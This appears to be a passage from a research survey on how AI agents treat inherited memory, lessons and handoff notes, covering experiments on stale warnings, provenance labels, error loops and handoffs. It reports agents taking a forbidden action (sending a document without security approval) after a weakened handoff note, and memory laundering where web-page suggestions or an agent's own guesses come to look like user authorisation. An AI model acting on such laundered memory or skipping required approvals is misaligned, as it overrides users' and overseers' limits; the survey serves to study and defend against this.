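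Each model read only lessons that it had written, so a model could do well by writing sensible lessons or by reading poor ones critically. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance" and advised future runs to keep using the more reliable tool. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson about a backup job that advised trying the other tool *in the same run* if the first one failed. A fresh session of Qwen applied this advice to its first choice in a new run, where nothing had failed yet, and so picked the worse tool. Giving each model's lessons to the other models would show how much of a model's performance comes from writing good lessons and how much from reading them critically, and whether having actually written a lesson makes a model more likely to follow it.

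Most of the effect came from tasks in which switching tools was at least defensible. The effect was +0.042 in the half of the tasks whose prompts stated that failures were independent one-off events, and +0.181 in the half whose prompts did not. Without that statement, a successor could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still faulty. The two halves contain different tasks, so comparing them isn't a strict test of the statement's effect, but it suggests that a lesson has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous.

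Changing the instructions for writing lessons also helped. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. Successors then chose the worse tool after a chance failure in 7.5% of runs, down from 11.6%. With a single set of instructions for both results, which also invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change, the rate was 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

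### Orders, reasons and plain facts

The unexplained order helps to separate obedience from trust. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, yet lessons swayed both models, so simple obedience to text in memory poorly explains how they responded to lessons. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much more obedient, following the order in 214 of 256 runs after the better tool had just succeeded and in 106 of 256 after that tool had just failed. It can hardly have been treating the order as more evidence about the tools.

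The order also differed from the lessons in who wrote it, because the models wrote the lessons and Nakayashiki's software supplied the order. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 might have ignored the order because it came without a reason or because it did not read like their own writing.

An earlier study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), found that the form of an instruction in memory can strongly affect whether a model follows it. Nakayashiki gave models six one-line memories from earlier sessions and let them look up the source of one before acting. The memory included an instruction to check a particular record first, identified either by its number or by a description of it as a record that could invalidate a direction the model was not currently planning to take. Claude Opus 5 chose the intended record in none of 40 runs when given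 only the number, and in all 40 when given the description. When the description was followed by the number, it chose the intended record in 2 of 40 runs, and in none in a repeat. The GPT-5.6 models followed both the number and the description.

Across the six models in the main comparison, the description outperformed the number by 35 percentage points. Across nine others, the gap was only 7 points and failed the test Nakayashiki had set in advance. Opus 5 followed the request again, even with the number attached, when a line approving it was added. Perhaps Opus 5 gives less weight to unexplained orders it finds in a file, but the study doesn't establish a mechanism. If so, Opus 5 might be less likely to follow a handoff note containing only "keep the old interface working" than one that also names a program calling parse_date.

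A note can also change a decision without containing any advice. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose the better of two poems, one of them the user's. It chose the user's poem in none of 40 attempts without a saved note and in 26 of 40 with one. One such note recorded that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart. It didn't mention poems and contained no request for praise. Opus may have inferred from it that the user's feelings needed protecting, though the note did not state that aim.

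### What the successors knew about the author

The prompt in *Lessons from Luck* described the memory items only as "saved from earlier runs of the task", without identifying who wrote them. It used the same words for lessons, irrelevant facts and unexplained orders. The +0.112 therefore measures the effect of the lesson's content, not of its attribution.

Authorship may still have played a part. The prompt also told the successor that it regularly ran the same tasks, so it might have inferred that it had saved the items itself, and the lesson's influence could depend partly on that inference. Actual authorship cannot explain the main contrast, though. Only the lessons from failures led successors to the worse tool, but the same model also wrote the lessons from successes.

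A direct test of whether authorship matters would be fairly cheap, because Nakayashiki has published the tasks, prompts and code, and the whole original experiment cost $543. A researcher could keep each lesson the same and introduce it as "memory items you saved" in one version and "memory items another agent saved" in the other. Qwen 3.8 Max would be a good subject because it chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs with a lesson from a chance failure, so a label could raise or lower the rate. With 256 runs under each label, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 8 points either way. Claude Opus 5.5 would be much less informative because its rate was zero, so a label could only raise it.

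Such a test would still be about the choice of a tool. Testing whether a successor adopts an aim would require a note containing an aim worth pursuing beyond the next step, and a task in which the successor could abandon that aim.

### Warnings that successors do not recheck

Part of the definition of a commitment is that an agent does not reopen the question without a reason. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied behavior that looks similar. The agent worked for a fictional software company and inherited six one-line memories. One reported that a discount had won new customers but hurt renewals, and advised against repeating it. A later record had withdrawn this warning, but the memory had not changed. Before deciding, the agent could look up the sources of two memories, and checking this one would have revealed the correction.

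In the main experiment, six Claude and GPT models saw an outdated warning and looked up the relevant memory in only 20.1% of runs. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, they looked it up in 66.9%. The stated prohibition apparently led the models to treat the question as settled. As a result, they followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 runs, and their decisions matched the current record in the other 34. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to fetch the correction for them, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

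The models changed course and followed the correction in all 32 runs where they found it themselves. They checked the warning in 88.7% of runs when four lookups were available, compared with 17.0% when two were available. This looks like an efficient use of limited attention, which is one of Bratman's reasons for having plans.

But trust in the source would produce the same behaviour without ownership. The prompt always attributed the memories to "earlier agent sessions and earlier analysts", described them as generally reliable, and instructed the agent to reason from them. Similarly, in the date-handling example, the line about the old interface could remain after the last program that calls parse_date is gone, simply because the successor works on the failing tests and never searches for callers.

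Nakayashiki also redirected this effort by adding one sentence, an instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options. In a test where the memories contained three warnings, one of them outdated, this raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. The outdated warning concerned the most tempting option, so the rule might work less well in other cases.

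### Whose aim the note records

A note can record an aim that came from someone other than its author. A fresh session that reads "The aim is to keep the old interface working" can't tell whether the user or the earlier session decided this.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested how much this kind of information matters. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both conversations of a pair. The user stated the claim in one conversation, and in the other it came from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a tool, an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then received the claim as a stored memory, along with a later task in which they could act on it. The table shows how often they took the action the claim implied.

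| Form of the memory | User had authorised it | User had not |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Claim with a separate field for its authority | 53.9% | 5.8% |

Without a source, the models could not tell the two cases apart. Describing the source in words helped only a little, but a separate field that classified the claim's authority made a large difference.

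Memory-writing software often loses this information. Zhan and colleagues tried seven sets of writing instructions with seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations the stored memory gave at least some claims more authority than their source had. One such error is recording the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) found that when an agent's own log lines went back into its history over several rounds, the model writing the memory treated many of them as evidence of permission.

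Labeling the source of a statement does not always change a model's actions much. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open models the same statement labeled as either trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of cases where the statement conflicted with the right action, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported the right action. The prompts also contained other, valid evidence for the right action, so the statement may have had little influence on the action under either label.

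None of these experiments labeled the text as the model's own, but they suggest that such a label could have an effect apart from any sense of ownership. A successor told "You wrote this note" also learns that the user did not write it. If it would otherwise have taken the line about the old interface for a user requirement, it might follow that line *less* often once it knows the aim was its predecessor's idea. Researchers testing the effect of authorship would need to state in every version whether the user had approved the aim. Otherwise, this loss of authority could hide a real attachment to the model's own notes.

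### Passing on a task

*Handoff Debt* is the study closest to ordinary handoffs in coding. The researchers started a Qwen agent on 75 problems from SWE-bench and interrupted it at 181 points, such as after its first edit or first test result. A successor running Qwen, Gemma or Devstral then continued from the same files. It received one of four kinds of handover: the files alone, the full record of the predecessor's actions, summary notes, or structured notes with fixed fields. The table gives the share of problems solved, followed by the median number of actions and tool results the successor needed.

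| Handover | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Full record | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

Notes mainly saved the successor from rediscovering what its predecessor had done. They cut steps by 20% to 46%, but the gain in solved problems was statistically significant only for Devstral. The full record cut steps by 57% to 59%, but the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. Files alone left the successor worst off when the predecessor had already failed a test and tried to fix it, because the files did not show what it had tested or why it had made the change.

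Notes written by one run of Qwen saved more steps when another run of Qwen read them (44% to 46%) than when Gemma or Devstral did (20% to 33%). The full record helped all three about equally. The difference fits the idea that a model finds its own notes easier to use, but the three models also work very differently without notes. In further runs, the researchers tried every pairing of the three models as predecessor and successor, but the predecessors left different partial work behind, so comparing the pairings would not isolate the effect of a model reading its own notes.

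These results measure whether a successor could complete a task, not whether it adopted an aim from the note. A successor succeeded if the official tests passed, and all four kinds of handover included the original problem statement, so it never had to take its goal from the note. If a note had stated an extra aim that no test covered, such as keeping an old function name, a successor could have ignored it and still scored full marks. The prompts also presented the handoff text as historical evidence and instructed successors to verify the files before relying on it, which probably discouraged them from treating anything in a note as settled. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) has a similar focus but is larger, with 300 coding tasks and six receiving models. Structured information helped all six models find the relevant parts of the code and helped most of them continue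 the work.

Models also pick up habits from full records. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen model wrote more detailed search queries after inheriting a larger model's history, and that larger models could adopt a smaller one's habits too. Summarising the history greatly reduced this effect, which fits the earlier results on copying.

Some theoretical papers address what a handover must preserve. Kato and Kato (2026), in *Handover of In-Context Learning State Across Session Boundaries*, propose storing decisions and constraints exactly, while condensing repeated evidence into statistics. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. Its successor must not pay again, and since the user has confirmed this invoice, it must not switch to a different one. The paper calls this point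 in the work a "commitment frontier", but the commitments come from the user's choice and the completed payment, so they bind the successor whether or not it regards its predecessor's aims as its own.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* also reports attempts to repair restrictions that a handoff had weakened. In one example, a reviewer found that an agent needed security approval before sending a document outside the company. The handoff note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. When the researchers replayed a set of similarly weakened notes, agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. After the researchers restored the full description of the restriction, no agent took it.

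In a related comparison, adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%, while adding only an explicit stop label reduced it to zero. The agents were instructed to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding, so obedience is enough to explain both results. For a successor with similar instructions, "do not delete parse_date" would probably protect the function better than "other programs may call parse_date", even though only the second gives a reason.

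## When an agent keeps rereading its own notes: does marking their origin matter?

In the experiments on stored lessons, a successor read one lesson and made one choice. Many agents also write their conclusions back into the store they read from, so a mistake in one session can look like evidence in later ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran this loop for 150 steps at a time to see whether errors spread or died out. Marking each record's origin brought no consistent benefit unless the marks tracked which records were true. The experiment tested beliefs about facts and did not cover aims.

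### A store that only grows

The store begins with ten records of one figure for an invented company, such as 68.91 million. Some records give the true figure, and the rest give a false one that differs by one digit. At each step, the software picks eight records at random, the model answers a plain question about the figure, and the software adds the answer as a new record. It never deletes records, and the prompt neither identifies the true figure nor warns about errors.

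Chen and colleagues summarise each model's behaviour with a copy function:

γ(j/8) = P(the model gives a false figure | j of the 8 retrieved records are false).

For Gemma 3 27B, the measured values were 0.10 with six of the eight records false, 0.93 with seven false, and 1.00 with all eight false. The table shows how many records in the store were false after each answer in two of Gemma's runs.

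| | Run that recovered | Run that errors took over |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Answer 1 | true: 9 of 11 (82%) | false: 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Answer 2 | true: 9 of 12 (75%) | false: 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Answer 3 | false: 10 of 13 (77%) | false: 12 of 13 (92%) |
| Answer 4 | true: 10 of 14 (71%) | false: 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Answer 150 | 11 of 160 (7%) | 159 of 160 (99%) |

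In both runs, seven of the first eight records Gemma saw were false. The first answer matters because the store is so small. While it holds only one true record, any eight records include at least seven false ones. A second true record makes it possible to draw six false and two true, and Gemma usually answered correctly when that happened. After a true first answer, the chances of drawing six, seven or eight false records are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.05, so the chance that the second answer is false is about

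0.51 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.51.

After a false first answer, it is about 0.95.

Chance may not be the whole explanation, however. The two runs used different invented companies, and a model that knows nothing about a company has no obvious reason to believe two records over six. Gemma may have found one of the two numbers more natural. In one set of runs, all five models' stores ended up contaminated for four of nine companies and mostly clean for the other five, which suggests that the particular figures mattered a great deal.

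### When errors die out

The share of false records tends to rise when the chance of a false answer is greater than that share. Suppose 1 record in 100 is false. Eight random records then have about an 8% chance of including a false one. If the model repeats a lone false record 25% of the time, 2% of its answers will be false, so the share of false records will tend to rise. If it repeats one only 5% of the time, 0.4% of its answers will be false, and the share will tend to fall. When few records are false and the model makes no new errors of its own, the threshold is repeating a lone false record 12.5% of the time.

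Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real places and their capitals. At the start, one record in ten was false and named another real capital. The threshold predicted the right direction in 353 of 360 runs, but errors took over in only 19 of the 360, so a rule that always predicted a decline could have been right in as many as 341. The researchers also took each copy rate from the run they were predicting, so the test confirms the arithmetic of the loop more than it shows an ability to forecast.

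Models were less likely to repeat a falsehood when they knew the fact better. When all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71.1% of the time in the third of cases where they knew the capital least well, and 41.1% of the time in the third where they knew it best. For the invented companies, the rate was 100%.

Stores usually ended near one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs on invented companies that began with 90% of records false, 173 ended with more than half the records false, 39 with less than a third, and eight in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o's in 14 of 20. The researchers had expected errors to take over in fewer than half of these runs. Sonnet's first answers were arguably reasonable, since nine records disagreed with one and it had no other information. Its mistake was to keep counting its own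 repeated answers as further evidence, though the question included no warning against this.

All these results depend on how the software picks records. With one false record in ten at the start, errors took over in 53% of runs when the software picked at random, but in 3% when it ranked records by similarity to the question, as many memory systems do. With nine false records in ten, ranking raised the rate slightly, from 93% to 100%. This comparison covers two models, with ten runs per model in each condition. Ranking tended to return the same records at every step, so the agent seldom reread its newer answers. This kind of loop therefore needs a store that returns the agent's recent notes, such as a progress log that the agent reads at the start of each session.

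### What the marks did

Marking where each record came from should help if a model mistakes its own repetitions for independent evidence. Chen and colleagues predicted that such marks would do no harm when most stored records were true, and the marks did none. When most records were false, the team expected the marks to lower both the copy rate and the number of runs in which errors took over, in at least four of five models. But errors took over less often in only two models, and the copy rate fell in only three.

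According to the paper's abstract, marking has no effect unless the mark correlates with truth. That claim is stronger than the results support, because marks seem to have changed some models' behaviour a lot. One model's copy rate fell from 0.799 to 0.220, while another's rose from 0.309 to 0.580. With only three runs per model in each condition, chance probably explains some of this. Without marks, errors took over in none of Gemma's original three runs, but in 30 of 44 later runs with the same settings. When the researchers substituted the larger set of unmarked runs, marks lowered the rate in three models, one fewer than they had required.

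A second experiment varied how accurate the marks were. All five models made fewer errors with scrambled marks than with misleading ones, and fewer still with informative ones. The scrambled marks used the same words but carried no information. They scored 0.856 on a scale where higher means more error, which is closer to the misleading marks than to the informative ones (the midpoint between those two was 0.664). The pattern was not perfectly regular, because two further sets of partly accurate marks broke the order in every model. Still, the experiment suggests that models do use marks, and that a meaningless one can do harm.

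Chen and colleagues say that the marks showed each record's origin, but they do not give the wording or layout, or say that any mark meant "written by you". Their experiment also cannot measure an attribution effect, because they did not test the same record with the model's name in one run and another agent's name in the next. If labeling a record with the model's own name made the model more attached to it, the copy rate should rise whether or not the record was true. The increase from 0.309 to 0.580 is consistent with that, but also with a misunderstanding of the marks, or chance.

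The experiment helps show when an accurate "written by you" label would be useful. Suppose a store starts with nine true records and one false one, and the agent then adds 40 copies of the false figure. The false records outnumber the true ones by 41 to 9. With accurate labels, the agent could set its 40 copies aside and see the original true majority of nine to one. In a store that started with nine false records, setting its own answers aside would leave a false majority. So even a perfectly accurate label might have failed in the mostly false stores, where Chen and colleagues hoped to see a benefit, because it would not have shown which records were true.

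On this view, a label matters because it indicates how reliable a record is, so it affects trust rather than commitment. How this applies to aims is less clear, because "Keep the old interface working" isn't true or false like a revenue figure. The nearest equivalent to truth is probably whether the user would endorse the aim, and in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, a separate field recording the user's authority had a large effect. Wang and Koch also give some reason to expect facts and values to behave differently. In their moral dilemmas, models moved toward views close to their own and resisted distant ones, but this pattern mostly did not appear with factual questions.

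Adding true records to the store worked more reliably than marking the existing ones, if done early. In stores that began mostly false, Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the 150 answers with true ones. Errors took over in 20% of runs when the true answers came first, 33% when they were spread out, and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% when none were replaced. The order was the same in a later set of 1,980 runs. A rule that admitted a new answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records left these stores about 99% false, whichever model was answering, because it rejected the corrections.

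### Labels on a single claim

Two other experiments labelled one claim instead of a whole store. In its control for source labels, the 2026 paper *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* gave models a wrong draft answer to questions they could answer correctly by themselves. GPT-4o mini switched to the wrong answer in 17 of 64 cases when the draft was attributed to "a teammate", 16 when it was attributed to "an unverified tool", and 18 when it had no stated source. Two other models responded similarly to all three versions. None of the labels named the model itself.

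Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to decline to answer. A tool result contained either a correct or a false code, and in some trials it also had a field saying that the record was "unchecked", among other added details. Opus had no way to tell a false code from a correct one, so it makes more sense to count both than to count false codes alone. It gave the recorded code in 25 of 36 trials without the warning and 18 of 36 with it, which may be a real drop in trust or may be chance. In the trials with a false code, the rates were similar, at 14 of 24 without the warning and 15 of 24 with it.

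Opus never gave the false code when it appeared only in an earlier assistant turn, either in 22 usable trials or in 24 more in a replication. When the false code was in a tool result, Opus gave it in 7 of 24 trials in the replication. Opus was therefore less persuaded by a statement that looked like its own than by a record from outside. However, the task had told it to retrieve a record, and only the tool result looked like one. In a third study, Bronder told Opus in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. Opus accepted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Whether the user presents text as a source to consult may matter more than whether it looks like the model's own.

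In a separate run, Opus could check the code with a tool that returned the correct one. It used the tool in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time.

### How a note loses its source

In an example from Bronder, an agent concludes, without checking, that a customer is on the enterprise plan. Four days later, the memory store returns this guess to a fresh session with a record number and a timestamp, and it looks like the result of a lookup.

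The apparent source of outside text can change in the same way. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that summarise what they have read into long-term memory. The summary may keep a suggestion from a web page but omit its source. A later session can then mistake the suggestion for part of the user's own history or an established way of working. In one set of tests, this happened in nearly every case.

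Xu and colleagues were concerned with text that comes to look like the user's, but a summary can also make outside text look like the model's. When the model summarizes somebody else's idea, it generates the sentence in its usual style, and the software may later return that sentence under "your memory". Labelling it "You wrote this" would then be misleading, because the model chose the wording but somebody else made the decision.

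*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the evidence behind agents' actions, recommends that when an agent writes a memory, details such as the authoring agent, the type of source, the supporting evidence and how the agent transformed that evidence be recorded. The survey also distinguishes direct observations from inferences. Without this information, a later reader can examine only the memory's content. Xu and colleagues keep the source in a record that the model cannot rewrite. Their software gives each claim no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the user has confirmed the claim.

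The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each stored lesson to the run it came from and prompts the agent to open that run when the lesson lacks detail, came from a failure or conflicts with another lesson. With such a link, a successor that reads "keep the old interface working" could look for where that aim first appeared. It might find a program that calls parse_date, a request from the user, or a remark on a web page. Each would justify a different response, even though the same predecessor wrote the note in each case.
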